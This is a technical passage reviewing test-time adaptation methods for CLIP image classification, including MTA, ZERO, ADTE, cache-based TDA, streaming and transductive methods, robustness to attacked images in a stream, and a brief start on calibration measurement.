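$$L(m, y) = -\sum_i y_i\,K(v_i - m)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,y_i y_j\;-\;\lambda_y H(y)$$

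K is a Gaussian function of the distance between $v_i$ and m, so the first term favors a mode close to many heavily weighted views. The second term gives more weight to views that agree, because $w_{ij} = \sum_c p_{ic}\,p_{jc}$ is large only if views i and j both confidently predict the same class. The entropy of the weights, H(y), keeps MTA from putting all the weight on one view.

MTA alternates between two updates. With the mode fixed, it recomputes the weights:

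$$y_i \leftarrow \frac{\exp\!\big((K(v_i-m)+\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}y_j)/\lambda_y\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big((K(v_k-m)+\lambda\sum_j w_{kj}y_j)/\lambda_y\big)}$$

With the weights fixed, it moves the mode:

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(v_i-m)\,v_i}{\sum_i y_i\,K(v_i-m)}$$

The search starts from the original image's vector, with all views weighted equally. Once both updates converge, MTA predicts the class whose text vector is most similar to m. It needs only the final vectors, so it could also run on a model whose owner keeps the weights private.

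With λ = 4 and $\lambda_y$ = 0.2, agreement between views can affect the weights more than closeness to the mode. Agreement can add up to 4/0.2 = 20 to the exponent, while closeness can add at most 1/0.2 = 5. Suppose 60% of the views predict dog and 40% predict cat, all with near certainty and at the same distance from the mode. In the first update, the agreement term is 12 for a dog view and 8 for a cat view, so each dog view gets about 55 times the weight of a cat view, and the dog views together get 99% of the weight. Views with uncertain predictions agree only weakly with the others, so they also end up with little weight. MTA thus behaves much like a confidence filter followed by a majority vote, but without a fixed cutoff.

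On the four ImageNet variants, MTA averages 61.6%, against 60.8% for TPT, and runs nearly three times as fast. On the ten other datasets, the two are nearly equal (64.6% and 64.8%). On satellite images, MTA lowers CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 38.7%. *GS-Bias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes training-free methods that modify image features for their "unstable benefits".

An ablation shows how much depends on the weights:

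| Weighting of the views | Average of 15 datasets | ImageNet-A | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, original image only | 62.1% | 47.9% | 42.0% |
| Equal weights (ordinary mean-shift) | 59.9% | 48.1% | 24.7% |
| Equal weights on the most confident 10% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 36.1% |
| MTA's weights | 64.1% | 57.4% | 38.7% |

Ordinary mean-shift, which relies on density alone, does worse than using only the original image. The useful information comes from the class predictions. When Zanella and Ben Ayed instead measured agreement between views by the similarity of image vectors, average accuracy fell to 63.2%.

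The MTA paper describes the method as free of hyperparameters, meaning only that $\lambda$ and $\lambda_y$ stay the same for every dataset. In its ImageNet trials, accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 69.3% depending on these two values, and the pair used for every dataset was among the best.

MTA also improves prompts that CoOp has learned from labelled images of the same dataset, whereas TPT usually makes them worse. With 16 training images per class, MTA raised CoOp's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.3% on aircraft and from 83.5% to 87.4% on satellite images. MTA hurts zero-shot CLIP on satellite images, but it helps there once the individual predictions are mostly right.

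### ZERO: one vote per confident view

Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, went further and removed the optimization altogether. Their method, ZERO, takes its name from a temperature of zero:

1. Make 64 views by random cropping and mirroring, and keep the most confident 10% as in TPT, which leaves six.
2. Set the temperature to zero.
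3. Add up the six predictions and answer with the highest class.

As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax gives all the probability to the leading class. Each kept view then contributes one vote, and ZERO counts the votes:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[\,c = \arg\max_k p_{ik}\,\big]$$

The filter has to come before the change of temperature, because at zero temperature every prediction has zero entropy.

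When the six votes split three to three, ZERO goes through the discarded views, from the lowest entropy upward, until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried six other rules, including a random choice and trusting the most confident view, and none was consistently better.

### Entropy minimization and the leading class

The case for ZERO starts from a proposition about TPT's objective. Let $\hat{c}$ be the leading class of the average prediction $\bar p$ before tuning, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which tuning lowers the probability of $\hat{c}$ on view i. If tuning minimizes the marginal entropy completely, and

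$$\bar{p}_{\hat c} > \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

then $\hat{c}$ is still the leading class afterwards.

The idea of the proof is short. The average probability of $\hat{c}$ after tuning equals its old value minus the mean drop, so the condition keeps it above zero. At minimum entropy a single class has all the probability and every other class has none. Since $\hat{c}$ has some, it must have all of it. (The full proof also relates $\delta_i$ to the gradient with respect to the prompt, using first-order approximations.)

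The proposition is weaker than it looks because its condition assumes nearly all of the conclusion. At zero entropy, one class has all the probability, so a class with any probability left must be the leading class. TPT also takes only one gradient step, which rarely brings the entropy close to zero.

Farina and colleagues ran TPT and checked whether the gradient step changed the top class of the average prediction. The class stayed the same for 95.7% of images on ImageNet, and for between 91.2% (ImageNet-Sketch) and 96.8% (ImageNet-R) on the four ImageNet variants.

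TPT's own answer, its prediction for the original image, can still change, but mostly toward the class that already leads the average.

### The jury argument and its premises

To explain why the combined prediction should beat a single one, Farina and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem, a classical result about majority votes. If N independent voters choose between two answers and each is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability

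$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$$

If five independent voters are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 16.3% of the time, and this error falls further as voters are added. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68.3% of the time. When there are many classes, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several other classes.

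In ZERO, the voters are views of one image. Farina and colleagues also apply the theorem to the average prediction by assuming that CLIP is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The average probability of a class should then be close to the share of views that choose it.

The weakest premise is that the crops' errors are independent, because the crops all come from one picture. If the object looks unusual, every crop is affected. Suppose crops are wrong 10% of the time on three quarters of the images and 90% of the time on the rest. The overall error per crop is still 30%, but a majority vote of five is now wrong on 25.4% of images, instead of the 16.3% expected under independence, and no number of extra crops can bring this below 25%. Voting removes errors that vary from crop to crop, but it makes an error more certain on images that most crops get wrong. *Better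 Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) reports a corresponding harm in image classifiers, where averaging over altered copies can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when total accuracy rises.

Farina and colleagues list the assumption that views are independent among their limitations, but their test of the argument avoids the problem by using different photographs, which are much closer to independent than crops of the same one. They averaged CLIP's predictions over different photographs with the same label and found a lower error than for single photographs on all five ImageNet sets.

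CLIP's predictions do vary between crops, though, so a vote across crops can change the result. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) reports an experiment with ten random crops per image, each at least 90% as wide as the original. All ten crops got the same prediction for only about 60% of the test images.

On whole images, CLIP's expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, was below 0.1 on all five sets. On the crops that pass the confidence filter, the error was much larger, always because CLIP was overconfident. Its accuracy on these crops was about the same as on whole images or higher. Farina and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to cropping, but they measured it after the filter, and keeping the six most confident predictions out of 64 would inflate confidence by itself. In either case, the classes that the kept views choose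 are still useful but their probabilities are misleading, so ZERO counts how many views choose each class and ignores the probabilities.

### When averaging and voting disagree

Suppose there are two classes and the filter has kept three crops:

| Kept view | Cat | Dog | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | cat |
| Crop 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog |
| Crop 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | dog |
| Combined | 0.577 on average | 0.423 on average | dog, 2 to 1 |

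The average picks cat because crop 1 is so confident that it outweighs the other two. The vote picks dog.

Which answer is better depends on how reliable the 98% is. If the three predictions were independent and calibrated, and cats and dogs were equally common, the right way to combine them would be to multiply. That gives 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.35 ≈ 0.137 for cat and 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 0.008 for dog, so cat would be almost 18 times as likely. Voting would therefore pick the less likely answer even though the premises of the jury argument hold. The reason to vote is that predictions on crops are overconfident. Crops 2 and 3 together favor dog by 2.8 to 1, so dog is the better answer only if predictions like crop 1's are right less than about 74% of the time.

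Voting does worse when a confident minority of views is right, for instance when one crop shows the animal's face and two show ambiguous fur. It also ignores the difference between 51% and 99% confidence, which is useful information when the model is well calibrated. For models that generate text, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead averages next-token probabilities over altered inputs to make use of each prediction's confidence.

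A third option is to average the raw scores before the softmax, which picks cat here. In *StableTTA*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) give an example in which voting, averaging probabilities and averaging scores produce three different answers. They consider averaging scores generally the most effective of the three with a single model. The choice seems to matter little for CLIP in practice, since Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that other ways of pooling the kept views changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

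### Accuracy and cost of ZERO

The MTA rows below come from Zanella and Ben Ayed and the others from Farina and colleagues. All use ViT-B/16.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the four variants | Average of the ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| TPT | 69.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
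| MTA | 69.3% | 57.4% | 63.6% | 76.9% | 48.6% | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| ZERO | 69.1% | 61.4% | 64.1% | 77.3% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| 80 templates, no adaptation | 68.3% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| MTA, 80 templates | 70.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 78.3% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| ZERO, 80 templates | 70.9% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 80.8% | 50.3% | 65.1% | 65.1% |

ZERO beats TPT by an average of two points on the four ImageNet variants, but about five sixths of that lead comes from ImageNet-A. On the other three, ZERO is ahead by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Unlike TPT, ZERO combines easily with the 80 templates, which add another 2.3 points.

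ZERO does less well on the ten other datasets, where it gains half a point over zero-shot CLIP and stays behind TPT. With the 80 templates, it does no better than the templates alone. The main cause is EuroSAT, which Farina and colleagues leave out of their main table and discuss separately. On EuroSAT, ZERO lowers accuracy from 42.0% to 39.6% with the single template, and from 50.4% to 43.8% with all 80. CLIP classifies only 35.2% of the confident satellite crops correctly, so the crops that vote on the label are less reliable than the original image. Farina and colleagues conclude that satellite images need their own augmentations and make a controversial benchmark. But without labels, an operator cannot directly check whether cropping lowers accuracy on a new kind of image.

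Voting also scored higher than two methods that use outside information. Starting from the same trained MaPLe prompts as PromptAlign, ZERO averaged 65.4% on the variants, against 63.6% for PromptAlign. In a comparison with RLCF, ZERO used ViT-B/16 to select the views and the larger ViT-L/14 to vote on them. It averaged 73.3% over the five ImageNet sets, against 72.3% for the best version of RLCF and 70.7% for the larger model by itself. ZERO's prediction here comes from the larger model and RLCF's from the smaller one, but both methods need to run both models on every test image.

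The clearest advantage is lower time and memory use. On ImageNet, ZERO took 0.06 seconds and 1.4 GB of memory per image, while TPT took 0.57 seconds and 17.7 GB. The gap should be narrower on a dataset with fewer classes, because TPT's time and memory use grow with the number of class sentences and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. ZERO still has to encode 64 images, while zero-shot CLIP encodes one.

### ADTE: a different entropy for each class

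Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, keep most of ZERO's procedure and change the rule that selects the views. CLIP learned from web data in which some things are far more common than others, and it is more confident and more accurate on the common ones. Wu and colleagues argue that this bias distorts the entropy of each view. They replace ordinary entropy, also known as Shannon entropy, with Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable exponent q:

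$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{1-q}\Big(\sum_{c} p_c^{\,q} - 1\Big)$$

As q approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. Below 1, small probabilities count for more. Take two views in a problem with 100 classes:

| View | Prediction | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 40% on two classes | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| B | 92% on one class, 0.1% on each of 80 others | 0.63 | 4.98 |

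View B scores slightly better under Shannon entropy, but view A, which has only two candidates left, scores much better under Tsallis entropy. Wu and colleagues point out that the correct class is nearly always among CLIP's top five or ten, even if it isn't first. They found that with a lower q, the selected views tend to have top candidates with higher similarity scores.

They also call the performance of Shannon entropy a lower bound for that of Tsallis entropy. This is true of the best q, since q can always approach 1, but the best q differs between datasets and finding it takes labels. Their full method, ADTE, therefore sets an exponent $q_c$ for each class automatically, between 0.01 and 0.9, and scores a view by

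$$\sum_c \frac{p_c^{\,q_c}}{1-q_c}$$

The score now depends on both the class a view favors and how confident it is. A view that gives one class 100% scores about 1 if that class has the lowest exponent and 10 if it has the highest. In the published formula, the classes that CLIP predicts most often get the lowest exponents. Taken literally, the formula would therefore count against views that are confident of a class CLIP rarely predicts, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of correcting the bias.

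ADTE is a streaming method because it keeps a memory of up to ten test images per class, labeled with CLIP's own predictions, to estimate how strongly CLIP favors each class. It uses the same estimate to correct the class scores directly, and it averages the predictions of the selected views instead of taking a vote.

The two uses of the memory contribute as follows, with ViT-B/16 and hand-written templates:

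| Version | Average of the four variants | Average of the ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| Corrected scores only | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Class-specific entropy only | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| Both (ADTE) | 66.5% | 69.0% |

The top row matches ZERO with templates. The new entropy accounts for most of the gain, especially on the ten other datasets. The whole method takes only 0.01 seconds longer per image than ZERO.

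A single-instance method could use Tsallis entropy with one fixed exponent, but not the class-specific version. With corrected scores throughout, replacing Shannon entropy with the fixed-exponent version adds an average of 0.6 points on the five ImageNet sets, and class-specific exponents add another 0.5. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested a fixed exponent of 0.5 without memory and got a similarly small gain, from 63.2% to 63.6% over 15 datasets.

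They had less success with the class-specific rule, which did worse than Shannon entropy with 2,000 stored images per dataset. They suspected that two images per class were too few for ImageNet. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues report 71.7% on ImageNet with one stored image per class and 71.8% with ten. But their memory keeps updating over the full stream, so its few images may be better examples.

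### Adaptation or test-time augmentation?

Combining predictions over altered copies of an image is an old practice called test-time augmentation. ZERO changes only CLIP's temperature, which it sets to the same value for every image, so it is debatable whether it adapts CLIP at all. Farina and colleagues present ZERO as test-time adaptation but also call it a strong baseline for test-time augmentation. Li and colleagues likewise use "adaptation" for averaging scores over crops.

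ZERO and MTA count as test-time adaptation only if the definition includes methods that change the prediction without changing the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues use this broader definition, under which both are single-instance methods, and place them among the methods that adapt only at the level of inference.

The term "adaptation" suits MTA better than ZERO, because MTA solves a small optimization problem for each image, fitting a mode and 64 weights. ZERO fits nothing, but it is a more useful comparison for methods that tune a prompt. Any method that minimizes marginal entropy must classify the views before its first step, so a paper proposing one can also report the accuracy of a vote over the same views with almost no extra computation.

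## 2024–2026: Methods for CLIP that learn from a stream of images

TPT, MTA and ZERO keep no information from one image to the next. This loses useful evidence when the images are related, for example when they come from the same satellite or show the same hundred species of flower. Streaming methods keep some of this evidence, but they also keep some of CLIP's mistakes.

### TDA: a cache of earlier images

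*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training-free dynamic adapter (TDA), the starting point for many later methods. TDA extends Tip-Adapter, which stores the image vectors of a few labelled training images per class and raises a class's score when a new image resembles that class's stored images. TDA has no labelled images, so it stores test images and labels them with CLIP's predictions, known as pseudo-labels.

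TDA keeps two stores, or caches. The positive cache holds up to three image vectors per class and starts out empty. After CLIP has classified a new image, two rules decide whether it goes in:

1. If the predicted class has fewer than three entries, TDA adds the image, however uncertain the prediction is.
2. If the class is full, TDA finds its entry with the highest entropy and replaces it if the new prediction has lower entropy.

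The entries therefore become more confident as the stream goes on, but at the beginning almost anything gets in.

The negative cache holds up to two images per class and follows the same replacement rule. It stores only images for which CLIP's prediction is moderately uncertain, with an entropy between 0.2 and 0.5. Each entry marks every class to which CLIP gave a probability above 3%, rather than a single class, and TDA lowers the scores of those classes for similar images.

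If v is the new image's vector, $t_c$ the text vector of class c and $q_j$ a stored image vector, all of length one, the new score of class c is

$$z'_c = 100\,v\cdot t_c \;+ \sum_{j \in P_c} 2\,e^{-5(1-v\cdot q_j)} \;- \sum_{j \in N_c} 0.117\,e^{-(1-v\cdot q_j)}$$

$P_c$ is the set of positive entries with pseudo-label c, and $N_c$ is the set of negative entries that mark c. The constants are those that Huang and colleagues used. Karmanov and colleagues write the negative term with two minus signs, which would cancel if taken literally. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one minus sign, which fits the purpose of the cache.

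The exponential gives close matches the most weight. A stored image identical to the new one adds 2 to its class's score, one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 adds 0.74, and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds only 0.16. Three perfect matches would add 6, the same as raising the new image's similarity with the class sentence by 0.06.

### One image, two caches

Suppose a picture of a cat has cosine similarities of 0.255, 0.250 and 0.200 with the sentences for dog, cat and car. CLIP gives dog a probability of 62.1% and answers dog. If the picture is the first in the stream and TDA reads its caches before updating them, both caches are empty, so TDA also answers dog. It then stores the picture under dog, because that class still has room. The entry stays until the class has filled with pictures that CLIP labels dog more confidently and one of them replaces it. Until then, it makes TDA more likely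 to label similar cats as dogs.

If the same picture arrives later, when every class has three correct entries, the result is different:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's score | 25.5 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Similarity to the three stored images | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Added by the positive cache | 1.06 | 2.89 | 0.49 |
| New score | 26.56 | 27.89 | 20.49 |
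| Probability, empty cache | 62.1% | 37.7% | 0.3% |
| Probability, filled cache | 20.9% | 79.0% | under 0.1% |

Suppose the negative cache holds the dog picture from the first section, which CLIP classified as 87.6% dog, 11.8% cat and 0.6% car, with an entropy of 0.40. The entry marks both dog and cat. At a similarity of 0.8, it lowers both scores by 0.10, so their order stays the same. A negative entry can affect the choice between two classes only if it marks one and not the other. The rule used by Karmanov and colleagues marks the classes to which CLIP gave higher probabilities, although they describe negative labels as ruling out classes with very low probabilities.

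The negative cache nevertheless helps in their experiments. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 60.8% with either cache alone and to 61.4% with both. On the ten other datasets, average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 60.4% with the positive cache, 60.1% with the negative one and 61.0% with both. Karmanov and colleagues chose the settings on labelled ImageNet validation images, so the ten other datasets are the better test. The method adds only four minutes to the 12 that CLIP needs to process the 50,000 ImageNet images.

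Karmanov and colleagues call TDA's setting single-image because the method processes one image at a time, but whatever its caches contribute comes from earlier images.

### Finding the right neighbors

A cache helps only if the stored images closest to the new one belong to the right class. TDA measures closeness with CLIP's image vectors, although CLIP was trained to compare images with texts, not with other images. In *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this choice by changing only the encoder that measures similarity between images, while keeping the stored images, the pseudo-labels and the order of the stream fixed.

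On ImageNet-A, the cache added at most 0.44 points with CLIP's own features. With features from the large version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text or labels, the same stored images added 19.7 points. Tamim and colleagues picked the best cache weight in each case, which requires labels. When they chose the weight on ImageNet-V2 instead, the difference was almost as large (0.0 against 19.2 points). DINOv2 is a second model with its own training data, so much of this gain comes from outside information. The experiment still shows that the stored images held far more useful evidence than the cache could retrieve with CLIP's features.

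Tests by Huang and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the cache produced TDA's published gain on ImageNet-A. Karmanov and colleagues report that TDA raised accuracy from 49.9% to 60.1%, but Huang and colleagues measured 48.8% with TDA, one point above zero-shot CLIP. The published gain more likely came from averaging over confident views, since cache methods differ in how many views of each image they use, from one to 64.

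### Running averages and graphs

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that caches slow down as the number of classes grows and do badly when a class has few entries or wrong ones. It proposes storing one vector per class, which accumulates information from the stream, and keeping no images.

Other methods also track how much the images of a class vary. They model each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of image vectors with center $\mu_c$ and spread Σ. A new image fits class c better the larger this quantity is:

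$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu_c)$$

DoTA and OGA score an image for each class by its squared distance from the class's center, with the sign reversed so that closer images score higher. Differences count less along directions where images vary a lot. If photographs of one flower species differ mainly in their background, an unusual background in a new photograph lowers its score only slightly. DoTA starts each center from CLIP's text vector and updates it as images arrive, while OGA estimates its Gaussians from up to eight confident images per class. *Online Gaussian Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that OGA's accuracy over repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on EuroSAT, so a single run on a dataset with few classes can be misleading.

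ECALP builds a graph whose nodes are the class sentences and the test images seen so far. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, each image has links to its three closest sentences and eight closest images. Labels start at the sentences and spread along the links in three rounds. An unusual photograph of a tulip may lie far from the sentence for "tulip" but close to another photograph that is near that sentence. The label can then reach the unusual photograph through the other one. TDA cannot pass labels indirectly in this way because it uses only the pseudo-labels of the stored images.

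### Views of one image plus a memory

Four methods combine a memory with the altered copies of the current image that single-instance methods use:

| Method | What it does with the current image | What it keeps for later images |
|---|---|---|
| BoostAdapter | adds its confident views to the cache for this prediction | TDA's two caches |
| DPE | tunes small shifts of the class vectors, then discards them | an image cache and slowly changing class vectors |
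| HisTPT | tunes the prompt | the tuned prompt and stored features from earlier steps |
| DynaPrompt | tunes some of several prompts | the prompts |

BoostAdapter takes no gradient steps, and its temporary entries give it something to retrieve even at the start of the stream. DPE shifts class vectors much as TPS does, but it also keeps a second set for images and updates both sets over the stream. HisTPT uses stored features from earlier images to help guide each prompt update.

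All four are streaming methods under the formal distinction, because earlier images can change the prediction for the current one. Accuracy alone does not separate the contribution of the views from that of the earlier images, but a second run with the memory emptied before every image would.

### TPT without its reset

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much discarding the changes helps. They varied how often TPT restores the original prompt and measured its accuracy over successive windows of 500 images. Accuracy declined over the stream, and the decline was more severe when resets were less frequent. Without resets, TPT did well in the first window, but its accuracy fell below 10% within the next four and ended near 3%.

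This is because the objective is to minimize marginal entropy, which is zero for every image in the stream if the prompt makes CLIP predict "cat" every time with full confidence. A single step from the original prompt cannot get close to such a prompt, but thousands of accumulated steps can.

Suppose the dog score exceeds the cat score by 0.5 on a typical dog picture, and each picture classified as a cat, rightly or wrongly, triggers an update that raises the cat score by 0.2 on all pictures. After three such updates in a row, the model classifies the typical dog picture as a cat too, and the resulting update raises the cat score further. Pictures classified as dogs have the opposite effect, but they become increasingly rare. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse to early errors in the parameters, which later updates reinforce.

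TDA avoids this loop because its pseudo-labels and entropies come from CLIP's original predictions, which the cache never changes. A wrong entry can make TDA misclassify similar images, but it cannot cause further wrong entries.

Huang and colleagues suggest three remedies for methods that tune parameters. The first is to reset the parameters at suitable intervals, although an operator without labels cannot directly determine which interval is suitable. The second is to use stored features in the update, as HisTPT does. In their tests, this prevented a collapse but did not improve on zero-shot CLIP. HisTPT averaged 57.1% on the four ImageNet variants, and zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.2%. The third is to reset the tuned parameters after every image and carry information forward only in a separate memory. They cite DPE, which averaged 62.3%, as an example.

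### Attacked images in the stream

Images submitted by other people can also corrupt a memory. Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice that are computed to make CLIP misclassify them, into the test streams of the ten datasets outside the ImageNet family. The table gives accuracy with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The figures evidently cover only the clean images, because unadapted CLIP scores the same with and without the attacked ones. The version of DMN shown, another cache method, uses a single view.

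| Method | Ten datasets, clean stream | Ten datasets, attacked images mixed in | EuroSAT, clean stream | EuroSAT, attacked images mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.9% | 55.9% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| TDA | 58.0% | 56.4% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| DMN, single view | 57.5% | 55.6% | 35.8% | 14.8% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.8% | 57.5% | 34.6% | 25.5% |
| ECALP | 59.0% | 57.5% | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| DPE | 57.6% | 57.4% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
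| DynaPrompt | 56.9% | 56.8% | 22.3% | 21.7% |

TDA lost 1.6 points, about three quarters of its advantage over zero-shot CLIP. Nearly two thirds of that loss came from EuroSAT, where TDA lost its entire gain. DMN's loss came entirely from EuroSAT, and on the other nine datasets it did slightly better with the attacked images than without them. DynaPrompt lost only 0.1 points, but it had gained only one point.

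Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store attacked images in memory. TDA's replacement rule would make this worse, because an attack can produce a wrong prediction with very low entropy, and the cache then keeps the attacked image over images classified correctly but with less confidence. EuroSAT may suffer most because it has only ten classes. Each class has hundreds of images but only three places in the cache, so a few attacked images with very confident predictions can fill them.

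Images that belong to none of the listed classes harmed most methods less. The exceptions were DPE, which lost 2.1 points although it had withstood the attacked images well, and OnZeta, a method that tracks how often each class has occurred, which lost 1.2.

An attacked image can fool a single-instance method about that image, but not about anyone else's.

### Classes that arrive in blocks

Most test streams are shuffled so that every class appears at a steady rate, but real streams are often less even. A fixed camera, for example, may record the same few objects for hours. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore introduced tests in which images of the same class tend to arrive close together, and a method, StatA, designed for them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with more methods and added their own, MOON, in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture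 Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*.

The tests draw each class's spread over the stream from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter that controls how concentrated the class is in time. In the most extreme version, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. These are average accuracies over ImageNet and the ten other datasets with ViT-B/16:

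| Method | Weak correlation | Medium | Strong | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| MTA (single-instance) | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| TDA | 67.7% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| OGA | 67.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| StatA | 67.0% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% |
| MOON | 66.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 73.9% |

MTA's accuracy stays constant because it treats each image independently. TDA and OGA do not collapse, but their lead over MTA shrinks to zero as the stream becomes more grouped by class. TDA probably loses its lead because, when the first cats arrive after a long run of dogs, its cache entries for "cat" are all misclassified dogs.

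StatA and MOON improve because correlation provides information about the images' classes. If CLIP assigns most of a batch to one class and scatters the rest over many others, the rest probably belong to that class too. Both methods use this information by classifying a whole batch of 128 images jointly, which researchers call transduction. Weak correlation provides little of this information, and MOON then does worse than TDA.

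### Batches that hold few of the classes

Joint classification carries a risk of its own. The operator supplies the full list of classes, perhaps 1,000 of them, but a batch of 64 images may contain only two or three. In a second series of tests, each batch stands alone and holds a limited number of classes:

| Method | 64 images, 1–4 classes | 64 images, 5–25 classes | 1,000 images, 5–25 classes | 1,000 images, 50–100 classes |
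|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| MTA | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| TransCLIP | 38.9% | 42.7% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| StatA | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| MOON | 74.6% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 69.2% |

TransCLIP, an earlier transductive method, loses 26 points when each batch holds one to four classes. It uses the images in the batch to estimate a center for every class on the list. If a class is absent, the estimate relies only on the small probabilities that images of other classes receive for it. The estimated center therefore moves into the middle of those images, and TransCLIP starts to assign them to the absent class.

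StatA and MOON prevent this by tying each center to an anchor that does not depend on the batch. In MOON the anchor is the text vector $t_k$. If $\hat\mu_k$ is the average of the images assigned to class k, and $n_k$ is the sum of their assignment probabilities, the new center is essentially

$$\mu_k = \frac{n_k\,\hat\mu_k + \alpha_k\,t_k}{n_k + \alpha_k}$$

which MOON then rescales to length one. A class with no support stays at its anchor, while a class with many images moves close to their average. With $\alpha_k = 0$ there is no anchor, which is Huang, Liu and colleagues' explanation for the collapse of methods like TransCLIP.

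StatA uses the same α for every class. MOON sets it to $1/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the geometric mean of the average and the highest probability that class k receives in the batch. Take a batch of 128 images in which dog has an average probability of 0.25 and a maximum of 0.99, while an absent class has an average of 0.0005 and a maximum of 0.02:

| | $n_k$ | $\alpha_k$ | Weight of the batch in the new center |
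|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 32 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Absent class, MOON | 0.064 | 316 | 0.02% |
| Absent class, fixed α = 1 | 0.064 | 1 | 6% |

MOON thus adjusts classes that seem to be present almost freely and barely changes the others. It also gives uncertain images less weight. In an ablation on batches of 64, removing the class-specific anchor weights lowered average accuracy from 72.4% to 69.0%, while removing the image weights lowered it by only 0.1 points.

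When ImageNet images arrive one class at a time, MOON reaches 82.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for zero-shot CLIP. Huang, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark, where most streaming methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP on such streams, while StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%. The benchmark is not independent confirmation, because it has the same first author as the MOON paper.

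The comparison with TDA is also uneven, because TDA classifies each image as it arrives, whereas standard MOON waits for a full batch. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested a variant that classifies one image at a time using a memory. With medium correlation, it still reached 73.0% on ImageNet, against 76.5% for the batch version. On textures it reached 44.1%, against 50.0% for the batch version and 43.5% for zero-shot CLIP, so nearly all of the gain there depended on waiting for the batch.

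## 2024–2026: Effects on confidence, unknown classes and resistance to attack

An operator may need more than accuracy from an adapted model. The model's stated confidence matters if a person will check the images it is unsure about. Some images may belong to none of the listed classes, and someone may have altered others to cause an error.

### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it answers with. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts m predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

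$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{m}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of predictions in bin k. Take 100 predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
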